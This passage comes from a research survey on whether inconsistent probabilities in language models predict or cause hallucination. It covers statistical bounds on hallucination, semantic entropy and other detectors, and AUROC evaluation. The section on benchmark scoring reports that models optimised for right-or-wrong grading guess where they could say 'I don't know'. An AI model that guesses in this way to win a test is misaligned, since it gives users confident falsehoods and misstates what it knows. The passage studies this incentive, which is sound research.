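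Other lists use "inconsistent" to describe what goes into a model. *HalluLens* (2025) and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) include contradictory or inconsistent training data, and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) includes inconsistent or ambiguous prompts. All of this is weak evidence against the suspicion, because surveys collect what researchers have already studied, and Huang and colleagues published theirs before Luo and colleagues made their suggestion.

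### Agreement as an explanation

In their survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) attribute both hallucination and poor reasoning to low "internal consistency". They define this as agreement among repeated samples, taken at three levels, of what a model expresses in response to one question.

At the response level, they compare complete answers. At the decoding level, they compare the tokens that different selection rules choose, such as always taking the most probable token or drawing one at random. At the latent level, they look inside the model and compare the answers that different attention heads favour. (An attention head is one of the many small units that do the work of attention in each layer.)

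When GPT-4o answered a counting question five times, it gave 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Liang and colleagues suggest the negative entropy of such a set of answers as a simple measure of consistency, which here is −0.97 bits. They define consistency as agreement between samples, extended to the model's internals, so it does not depend on whether the model's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Some benchmarks they review come closer to testing probabilistic consistency because they check a model's answers to negated or reversed questions, but the definition does not require this.

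They illustrate the three levels by asking Llama3-8B-Instruct to count the full stops in a short string of punctuation. At the response level, five written answers, each with a chain of thought, were 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. At the decoding level, five rules for selecting tokens gave 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. At the latent level, leaving only one attention head active in a layer gave 0, 0, 5, 4, 4 and 4 for six different heads. They conclude that agreement rises from the latent level to the decoding level, then falls in the written responses.

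The numbers only partly support this. The written answers and the selection rules each produced four identical answers and one odd one, so both sets have an entropy of 0.72 bits. The written answers look less consistent only by variance, because their odd answer is further from the others. More importantly, the majority answer was 3 at one level and 4 at the other. At least one of these is wrong, so agreement among four of the five answers did not guarantee a correct answer even in the paper's own example.

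Liang and colleagues accept that agreement and correctness differ. Their hypothesis, "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness", is that greater consistency makes a model more correct on average. Greater consistency strengthens both true and false content, but they expect the true content to gain more because most of the training text is true.

Whether the hypothesis holds depends on how the errors are distributed across questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 700 questions and 0.2 on the other 300. It would get 480 right on average, but 700 if it always chose its more probable answer. A second model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 400 questions and 0.4 on the other 600. It would also get 480 right on average, but only 400 if it always chose its more probable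 answer. The hypothesis therefore holds for the first model but not for the second.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Liang and colleagues cite a gain of about 17.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also cite several studies in which models failed to improve by checking their own work, but reply that many of these studies used puzzles unlike anything in the training text. That reply limits the hypothesis to questions where the training text already favours the right answer. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the number of relevant documents falls, so many hallucinations concern facts for which the training text does not favour the right answer. On such facts, greater agreement between answers may only replace varying errors with consistent ones. Müller and colleagues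 note that detectors that look for disagreement miss these consistent errors.

### Facts that appear once

Statistical accounts explain hallucination without referring to either kind of consistency. In 2024 Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. In the setting as Das and Srivastava (2026) restate it in *Innovation*, a source such as Wikipedia produces statements with certain probabilities, and every statement it can produce counts as true. A model learns from a sample of these statements and then produces its own without a prompt. It hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that the source never would.

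Suppose the training data contain a million birthday statements, counting repeats, and 200,000 of them appear only once. Famous people's birthdays recur many times, while others may appear only in an obituary. Alan Turing estimated that the probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen once. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would therefore be missing from the training data. The total probability of these missing statements is called the missing mass.

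For this theorem's special definition of calibration, we group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group has the same total probability under the model as under the source.

Suppose the missing birthdays belong to 100,000 people. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and the data give no reason to prefer any of them, so the model gives all 36.5 million statements the same probability. The source gives these statements a total probability of 20%, all of it on the true dates. A calibrated model must also give them 20% in total, but its even spread puts only about 0.05% on the true dates and about 19.95% on the false ones. About one in five of the birthdays the model produces will therefore be false.

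The number of birthdays that appear once, 200,000, indicates how many others are missing from the data. The model's errors here are on the missing birthdays, and it may have memorised all 200,000 that appear once.

The general bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − η, is

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − 2K / (η|U|)

K is the largest number of true statements that the source could contain, and |U| is the number of possible statements absent from the training data. If |U| is 100,000 times K, the last term is 0.0004 at 95% confidence. The bound assumes that true statements are rare among possible ones. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability under the source.

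### From producing statements to judging them

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues generalised this result by relating the production of valid statements to judging whether a statement is valid. A model that can produce valid statements can also judge them, because we can accept any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. A model that judges badly by this test must therefore also produce errors.

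The proof is short. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. P is the distribution of the training text, which for simplicity contains no errors, and Q is the model's distribution. We accept a string if Q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. The test set consists half of valid strings drawn from P and half of errors drawn at random. If m is the share of this test set that we misjudge, then

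2m = P(rejected strings) + (share of E that we accept)

Every error that we accept has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E that we accept is at most Q(accepted errors). Next, P(rejected strings) is at most Q(rejected strings) + δ, where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that P and Q give to the accepted strings. The rejected strings consist of errors and valid strings. Each rejected valid string has a probability of at most 1/|E| under Q, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. Adding these up gives 2m ≤ Q(E) + |V|/|E| + δ, or

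Q(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Q(E) is the probability that the model produces an error. The first correction is small when possible errors far outnumber valid outputs. For questions, it is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the correction is about 0.5%. If we misjudge 10% of the test set and δ is 1%, the model errs at least 18.5% of the time.

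The other correction, δ, is a weak measure of calibration because it compares P and Q at only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues explain why ordinary pretraining should keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted strings too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities up or down together would reduce the training loss, and training will usually find such a simple improvement. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good responses).

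They also give a version for facts that follow no pattern. With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and s is the share of examples whose question appears with an answer only once. Because s is a share of examples rather than of distinct facts, it is 2/10 if two birthdays appear four times each and two others appear once each, even though half of the birthdays appear only once.

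The corrections can be large. With s at 20% and a million birthday examples, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 7.7% minus δ. With 100 million examples, the 7.7% rises to about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learning method has an error rate barely above s, so for large datasets 20% is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

### A consistent model that hallucinates

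None of these proofs depends on the model being inconsistent. Q is a single valid probability distribution, and it still produces errors. One possible objection is that Q is consistent only about strings, and that a model whose probabilities were also consistent about facts would do better.

But a model can be consistent and still lack the facts it needs. A model with no information about a woman's birthday could give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It would then give "in January" a probability of 31/365 and "not in January" 334/365. These probabilities are consistent, so nobody could make a Dutch book against the model. If it has to name a date, though, it will be wrong with probability 364/365. So a model can hallucinate without having inconsistent probabilities, although inconsistency might still contribute in some cases.

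A consistent model can also fail on matters that its training text covers well. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model cannot distinguish the sentences. If it gives "her" a probability of h and "his" a probability of 1 − h, its probabilities are consistent, but its error rates on the two sentences are 1 − h and h, which average to one half whatever h is.

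They suspect that a similar limitation explains why DeepSeek-V3 counts two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its chain of thought, correctly counts one D.

In the birthday example, the model's probabilities already reflect its ignorance, and it hallucinates only because it names a date instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Guessing a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so a model optimised for such tests should guess.

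They propose that each question should include a confidence threshold t and that the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is one point, and guessing the birthday would lose about 0.99 points on average. A model trained on this scoring could learn to admit ignorance without changing its probabilities for the dates. Those probabilities are already consistent, so trying to make them more consistent would not help.

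Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model can avoid hallucinating if it may decline to answer. A system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of its training text, so δ would be large.

### Innovation, and what the theorems leave out

Das and Srivastava find that, in Kalai and Vempala's setting, even a model that gives up calibration could avoid hallucination only by repeating its training data. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from the training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since all the training statements are true by assumption. Conversely, a model that innovates gives some probability to at least one unseen statement. That statement has at most a K/|U| chance of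 being true, so the model almost certainly hallucinates.

The hallucination rate is also close to the innovation rate. With probability at least 1 − η, it is at least the innovation rate multiplied by 1 − K/(η|U|). If |U| is a thousand times K and the innovation rate is 20%, the hallucination rate is at least 19.6% with probability at least 95%. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, this one doesn't require unseen statements to have the same expected probability under the source, and it doesn't weaken as the training data grow.

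The theorem's weak point is its assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A person or language model that has learned to add can work out that 3,841 + 2,977 = 6,818 without ever having seen this sum. The theorem counts the answer as innovation and treats it as no more likely to be true than any other number. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but it leaves out what the model has learned about arithmetic.

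Das and Srivastava also tested the relation on a small scale. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. They compared the share of each model's sentences that were new with the share that judges rejected. The two shares rose and fell together, whether the judge was a human or one of four language models. But the judges decided only whether a sentence could be a review, not whether it was true. Models that use only the previous one or two words also tend to produce both more new sentences and more nonsense, so the result is weak evidence about false claims from a modern chatbot.

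More generally, the failures that the theorems explain may not be the ones users encounter. The bounds apply to models that have only been pretrained. Kalai and Vempala's version has no prompts, and it defines truth as whatever the source can produce. A deployed chatbot has been trained further, may search the web, and can decline to answer.

Das and Srivastava reply that their simplifications make the results conservative, so the conclusions should hold in realistic settings and may even be stronger there. Kalai and colleagues similarly expect real training data, which contain errors, to produce more errors than their bounds require. This answers the objection about clean data well, but it doesn't address training after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid the bound by departing from calibration, which developers can encourage by rewarding "I don't know".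 The theorems therefore explain why pretraining produces falsehoods about rare facts, but they can't be used to predict how often a particular chatbot will produce them.

### Wrong answers about known facts

Language models sometimes hallucinate about facts they can state correctly when asked about them separately. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute these hallucinations to strong associations from pretraining. In their account, a prompt activates competing paths to an answer, and a path that was common in the training text can determine the answer even when the prompt supports a different path.

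One example from Hu and colleagues asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because text about short distances usually involves walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Hu and colleagues show that the odds of the tempting answer over the right one are at least roughly proportional to how often each path occurred in pretraining. But they assume that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two paths, so the more frequent path must be favoured. The theorem therefore describes the proposed mechanism but doesn't give evidence that models use it.

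The researchers wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists except for one fact that rules out one of them. Four families of models had to choose between the two names without using the web. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong, and six of the eight model settings made no errors.

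Two separate questions checked whether the model knew the decisive fact about each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning effort answered both correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Depending on which of the eight settings was used, the model had answered both factual questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%. Missing knowledge cannot fully explain these errors, although models erred much more often when they got at least one factual question wrong.

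A second test used 500 everyday choices in which the prompt contained the decisive information. In one, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk without it. One model chose to walk. GPT-5.2 made 44 errors on this test, Gemini 18, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

These results establish that models often fail to use facts that they can state. Hu and colleagues could not establish that pretraining frequency is the reason, because they had no access to the training data and could not measure the frequencies. Their one related test found the opposite of what that explanation would suggest. The wrong candidate was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions about scientists, judging by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, and every model made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest.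 Hu and colleagues suggest that errors depend on how often a scientist appears with a particular award, institution or field, not on overall fame. That may be right, but testing it would require counting those pairings in a training set that researchers can inspect.

These failures fit Luo and colleagues' suspicion better than any others in this literature. A model that correctly states that Einstein formulated the theory of special relativity, and then picks Einstein as the physicist who did not, has contradicted itself. But as with "2x = 8" and "x = 3", any wrong choice by a model that knows both facts contradicts its other answers. A common association could therefore cause the contradiction by producing the wrong choice.

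The same errors are also evidence against treating agreement among a model's answers as almost equivalent to correctness. Hu and colleagues tried to use semantic entropy to detect Llama 3.1 8B's errors on the questions about scientists. The AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, because the model often gave a wrong scientist as consistently as a right one.

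## Testing whether inconsistency predicts hallucination

Researchers can test whether inconsistency predicts hallucination the same way they test any hallucination detector. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes the usual design. A model answers a set of questions, each answer is labelled as a hallucination or not, and the detector gives each answer a score that should be higher when a hallucination is more likely.

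Testers have to label the answers by comparing them with known facts. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) uses the term "strong hallucinations" for responses that are logically incoherent and so cannot be true. Testers should leave these out for the same reason they should leave out "2x = 8" followed by "x = 3".

The score has to come from outputs other than the answer being labelled. For Ajax and Bex, testers could label the model's reply to the open question of which direction Ajax is from Bex, and calculate the score from its answers to two separate yes-or-no questions. One simple score is the negation gap, which is how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation are from adding up to 1. If "south" counts as "not north", the gap is 0 for Model 1 and 0.2 for Model 2.

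Labelling the yes-or-no answers themselves would build part of the result into the test, because a model that gives the same answer to a statement and its negation must have got exactly one of them wrong, however much it knows. Li and colleagues put 480 such pairs of questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. Judging by the probability of the first word of its answer, it favoured "no" for both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" for both in 4. At least 200 of its 960 answers were therefore wrong, whatever the facts are.

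The next step is to compute the AUROC. Suppose two wrong answers have negation gaps of 0.30 and 0.05, and three correct answers have gaps of 0.10, 0.02 and 0. The wrong answer has the larger gap in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its scores are not calibrated. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, uses the AUROC as its main measure.

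The last step is to compare the inconsistency score with a plain confidence score, such as the probability the model gives its chosen answer. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found that this probability helps to separate right from wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. An inconsistency score is useful evidence for the suspicion that inconsistency predicts hallucination only if it improves on predictions made from the confidence score alone.

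Measuring inconsistency may not improve on confidence as a predictor of errors, because some models are more inconsistent when they are less certain. Li and colleagues found that Jev's average negation gap was 0.142 when it gave a statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. If Jev is also wrong more often when it is uncertain, its negation gap will predict errors even if inconsistency has nothing to do with them. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was about as large when the model was confident (0.272) as when it was not (0.296), so its gap and its confidence could carry different information. Testers can check whether the gap helps predict errors by comparing answers that have the same confidence but different gaps.

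High AUROCs also need checking. For every value above 0.85, *PARALLAX* (2026) resamples the test questions 1,000 times and accepts the result as reliably high only if the lower end of the 95% interval is at least 0.80. It also shuffles the labels, which should bring the AUROC down to about 0.5, and compares the detector with one that uses only surface features of the text. If the detector beats this baseline by less than 0.05, that suggests it has learned something about how the benchmark was written. An inconsistency score could have the same problem if the harder questions in a test also had more awkward negations.

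### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is a well-known detector that researchers evaluate in this way. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and others developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. The first step is to sample several answers to one question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, draw ten at a temperature of 0.5. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

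−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1932 five times, 1930 three times and 1923 twice. The entropy of these answers is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats. If all ten answers give the same year, the entropy is 0, even if the year is wrong. The detector treats high entropy as a sign of error.

The first result shows that the model is uncertain, but not that it is inconsistent. Its probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three different years add up to one. If it also gave "1932 or 1930" a probability of 0.8 and "not 1932" a probability of 0.5, all these probabilities would be consistent. A historian with incomplete records might reasonably assign the same ones. Semantic entropy's success at detecting hallucinations is therefore evidence that models often hallucinate when they are uncertain, but it is not evidence about whether their probabilities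 are consistent.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, disagrees and describes semantic entropy as a special case of a Dutch book that exploits a model for giving one claim different probabilities under different phrasings of a question. But semantic entropy uses samples from a single phrasing. If a model gives the three years the same probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under every phrasing, its entropy is 1.03 nats, but this Dutch book can't exploit it. A model that always answers 1932 to one phrasing and always 1930 to another has an entropy of 0 for both, yet an opponent could make money from it whichever year is right.

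### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues measured how common self-consistent errors are, which semantic entropy cannot detect. For each question they took the model's most probable answer, found by choosing the most probable token at every step, and labelled it by comparison with a reference answer. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at random. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent if at least one differed. (Their "inconsistent" refers to disagreement between samples, not to the rules of probability.)

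The study tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

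The researchers then built two test sets for each model, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors, and mixed each with an equal number of correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
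| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier, combined with one for a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Part of the fall in semantic entropy's AUROC comes from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. An answer that did not vary across 15 samples will rarely vary across the ten that the detector uses, so nearly all the selected errors should have an entropy of about 0. An error with an entropy of 0 can at best tie with a correct answer, and a tie counts as half. If every error had an entropy of 0, the AUROC would be half the share of correct answers that also had an entropy of 0, so at most 0.5. The observed 0.46 is what we would expect if that share were 92%.

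The same selection makes semantic entropy look better on the other test set, where every error comes from a question on which the samples disagreed. A user would encounter both kinds of error. If they were equally common and the correct answers were similar in the two sets, the overall AUROC would be the average of the two AUROCs, about 0.67. It would be lower if self-consistent errors were more common than the other kind.

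The classifier's inputs are the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes the answer. Tan and colleagues did not use these to select the errors, so the selection does not explain the classifier's fall from 0.92 to 0.79 in the same way. The fall suggests that the hidden states for self-consistent errors are also more like those for correct answers. The classifier also generalised less well to these errors. When the researchers trained it on trivia and tested it on science, its AUROC was 0.91 for inconsistent errors but only 0.73 for self-consistent ones.

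A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

A test of probabilistic consistency would be most informative on these errors. A model might answer "south" in every sample and still give "yes" a probability of 0.6 when asked whether Ajax is north of Bex. The negation gap could then reveal an error that semantic entropy misses. But if the model were as coherent as Model 1, the gap would not reveal the error. Tan and colleagues did not ask related questions, so their results do not show which case is more common. The researchers suggest that the errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced in later training. A misconception that people state in many different ways could well leave a model with consistent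 but false beliefs.

### Agreement between layers

Some detectors look for disagreement inside the model instead of between its answers. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and only the last layer normally produces the probabilities for the next token. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, applied the model's final conversion step to the earlier layers too, to see which answer each layer favoured. In a model with L layers, their measure is

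internal consistency = (number of earlier layers that favour the final answer) / (L − 1)

If a 32-layer model answers "true" and 22 of its 31 earlier layers favour "true", its internal consistency is 0.71. The study tested four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on true-or-false questions. On average, chains of thought that led to wrong answers had lower internal consistency than those that led to right ones.

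To improve majority voting, Xie and colleagues weighted each sampled chain of thought's answer by the chain's internal consistency. If three chains end in "true" with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and two end in "false" with weights of 0.8 and 0.7, "false" wins by 1.5 to 1.3. Across the models, the weighting improved accuracy by 1.8% to 4.9%.

But internal consistency also fell when the models wrote a chain of thought instead of answering directly, even though their answers became more accurate. Among chains of thought, lower agreement between layers still went with more errors. A detector would therefore need a different threshold for each way of prompting the model.

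The measure also has little to do with the rules of probability, because it compares several readings of one answer rather than the probabilities of related statements. The readings from earlier layers also aren't probabilities that the model uses to choose its answer. On one set of logic problems, the second-to-last layer of Llama 2 7B gave "True" a probability above 90% regardless of the question, and Xie and colleagues had to correct for such biases before comparing layers.

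### Scoring the reasoning together with the answer

Models that reason at length before answering can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give an example in which a small DeepSeek model is asked in which city the company founded by Robert Smith is headquartered. Three of four outputs give New York, but one chain of thought reaches that answer through the firm Smith Barney, another through Ogilvy, and a third through a company called "Smith & Nance". The answer is wrong, yet a detector that compares only the answers would register that most of them agree.

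Their method, RACE, takes the model's main output and five sampled ones. A smaller model first reduces each chain of thought to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how strongly the sampled chains of thought contradict the steps of the main one;
- how much the sampled answers vary, using a refinement of semantic entropy called SINdex;
- how poorly the main chain of thought predicts the sampled answers;
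- what share of the people, places and other named things in the original reasoning disappears when it is shortened.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, RACE had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.81 across seven reasoning models. Semantic entropy had only 0.52 to 0.56 on the six models where the researchers could compute it. SINdex, which uses only the answers, had 0.74 to 0.78, so most of RACE's improvement over semantic entropy came from a better way of comparing answers, not from looking at the reasoning.

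The reasoning does add some information. For one of the DeepSeek models, the AUROC was 0.75 with the variation in answers alone, 0.75 with the contradictions in reasoning alone, and 0.78 with all four scores. Wang and colleagues write that RACE consistently outperforms the strongest existing detectors on reasoning models, but for the model QwQ-32B on SQuAD, another set of questions, RACE had a lower AUROC (0.77) than SINdex (0.79) and semantic entropy (0.80).

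Contradictions between chains of thought, like varying answers, can come from a model whose probabilities are consistent. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to Smith having founded one company and 0.5 to his having founded another, two samples will contradict each other half the time. Both samples come from the same valid distribution, so the frequency of contradictions again measures uncertainty.

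### How a chain of thought hides the cues

A chain of thought can make errors rarer but harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, first tested this on multiple-choice questions, using the model's probabilities for the options as the detector. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason was right 67% of the time without a chain of thought and 88% with one. The chain of thought also reduced the entropy of the model's probabilities by 93% and the detector's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.70.

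Part of this fall could occur even if reasoning had no effect on the cues, because the chain of thought removed almost two-thirds of the errors, and those may have been the easier ones to detect. But Cheng and colleagues also looked at the questions the model still got wrong. Its wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than its answers in general when it didn't use a chain of thought, but when it did, their probabilities were about as high as those of its answers in general.

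The AUROC of the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B also fell on the same questions, from 0.86 to 0.77. But the model was almost 98% accurate with a chain of thought, so the 0.77 is based on only about 27 wrong answers and could easily be off by 0.1. The MMLU result is more reliable because the model still made more than a thousand errors there. Its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76, and the DeepSeek version's fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

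A model's confidence in its final token can be misleading. Suppose a model writes one of two chains of thought, each half the time. After the first it gives option B a probability of 0.99, and after the second it gives option C a probability of 0.99. The model appears almost certain in any single output, but by the law of total probability, it answers B with a probability of only about 0.5. Its uncertainty is in which chain of thought it writes, so a detector can measure it only by sampling the reasoning again.

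This probably explains why, in the larger experiments that followed, detectors that compare several samples degraded less than those that use internal states or ask the model how certain it is. Cheng and colleagues also found that recent detectors lost their usual advantage over perplexity when models reasoned first. The 0.99 and 0.5 are answers to different questions, so they don't make the model inconsistent. But a tester comparing inconsistency with confidence has to decide which of the two to count as the model's confidence.

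### Scoring inconsistency itself

None of the detectors described so far checks whether the probabilities of related statements are consistent. A brief search of preprints found no study that measures this consistency for each question, using negation, exclusivity or order, and then tests whether the measurement predicts a hallucinated answer to that question. The search may have missed one, but Luo and colleagues' suspicion seems not to have been tested directly. The closest result is Potash's finding that larger gaps go with larger errors, but those errors are inaccurate probability estimates, not false statements in a model's output.

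Three related papers study consistency or negation, but they do not measure probabilistic inconsistency. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a "logical consistency" score, which measures whether altered versions of a claim contradict the model's answer, as judged by another model. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) checks whether an answer stays the same when a phrase such as "I am not sure" is added after the question. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) uses negation to test models as judges of hallucination. The models became biased towards calling negated texts hallucinations, and more confident in their wrong judgements.

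One reason for the missing test may be that researchers like measuring inconsistency because it requires no labels. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put the chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election at 50% and the chance that someone else would win at 55%. It also gave a 3% chance that a conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". Each pair of answers is inconsistent whatever happens, but nobody can yet label the forecasts right or wrong. Most other measurements, such as the PROBCT percentages, describe a whole model rather than its individual answers.

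Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant details to questions about stock returns could increase incoherence tenfold. These details do not change the facts or what the model knows about them. If the same happens with factual questions, an inconsistency score will partly reflect the prompt's wording, which would make it a weaker predictor of errors.

Li and colleagues come closer to a test on single questions, although they compared inconsistency with human disagreement, not errors. For 100 of their items, 100 people had each chosen one of three labels. Qwen3.8-27B's negation gaps tended to be larger on items where people disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.45. For Jev the correlation was 0.08, which could be due to chance. If human disagreement is a rough sign of difficulty, inconsistency may increase with difficulty in one model but not in another.

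The two models also rarely had large negation gaps on the same questions. The rank correlation between their label probabilities was 0.87, but the correlation between the sizes of their gaps was only 0.18. This counts against the idea that some questions are hard in a way that makes every model inconsistent, at least when the answers depend on a supplied text. Questions about rare facts could still have this effect when models have to answer from memory.

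Results may also depend on how the probabilities are obtained. Qwen3.8-27B's average gap was 0.293 when Li and colleagues used the probability of its first word, and 0.122 when they asked it to write down probabilities. The total probability of a statement and its negation was too low with the first method and too high with the second. Because 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of the written numbers, many questions would have exactly the same gap, and a detector could not rank them.

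Dragonevskiy's preprint, which has had no outside review, compares inconsistency across types of fact. His measure has a maximum of 0.5 for pairs of related questions. Qwen2.5-7B typically scored 0.43 on questions about which mountain is higher and 0.48 on which river is longer, but 0 on questions about capitals and people's ages. He concludes that the model is inconsistent about the relations it does not know for sure. That would support the suspicion that inconsistency predicts hallucination, but he does not report how often the model was wrong about each relation.

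Results for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B also make this reading doubtful. Its typical value was 0 for all these relations, and it is unlikely to have learned more about mountains and rivers than the 7B model. Dragonevskiy found that both models gave almost every statement a probability close to 0 or 1, and he suspects that some of their apparent coherence is unfounded confidence. Like Model 1, such a model can be wrong and still have no negation gap.

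Measurement errors can also look like inconsistency. In one of Dragonevskiy's question formats, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the model's recorded answers, so he had to discard the first run. The conflict between question formats revealed the fault, but his check that most of the probability fell on valid answers did not.

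Even a correctly measured gap can be unrelated to whether a statement is true. Dragonevskiy gives a simplified case in which half the writers in a training text assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it wrote 80% of the formal passages, and those who deny it wrote 80% of the informal ones. A model that has learned this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. The gap of 0.6 measures how closely opinion follows style, and it is the same whether the claim is true or false. Such a gap would help to predict hallucination only if models were also wrong more often about claims on which people disagree.

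## Testing whether reducing inconsistency reduces hallucination

Inconsistency and hallucination could be correlated because they share a cause, such as the rarity of a fact, so only an intervention can test whether inconsistency causes hallucination. Researchers have to make a model more consistent while keeping everything else that could reduce falsehoods the same, including the evidence in the prompt and the correct answers used in training.

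A fair comparison also has to keep the share of questions answered the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After a change that makes it more consistent, it answers only 60 and gets 10 wrong. Its error rate has fallen from 40% to 17%, but it now gives 50 right answers instead of 60. Its 60 answers should be compared with the 60 in which the original model was most confident. If 10 of those were also wrong, the change lowered the error rate no more than withholding the original model's 40 least confident answers would have.

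### Averaging over orders of the evidence

The simplest way to remove an order effect is to average over orders. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2026) studies questions with two possible answers, such as whether some evidence supports a claim. The evidence comes in n short passages whose order should not matter. The paper measures the spread of a model's answers as the average distance between its probability in each order and its mean probability over all orders.

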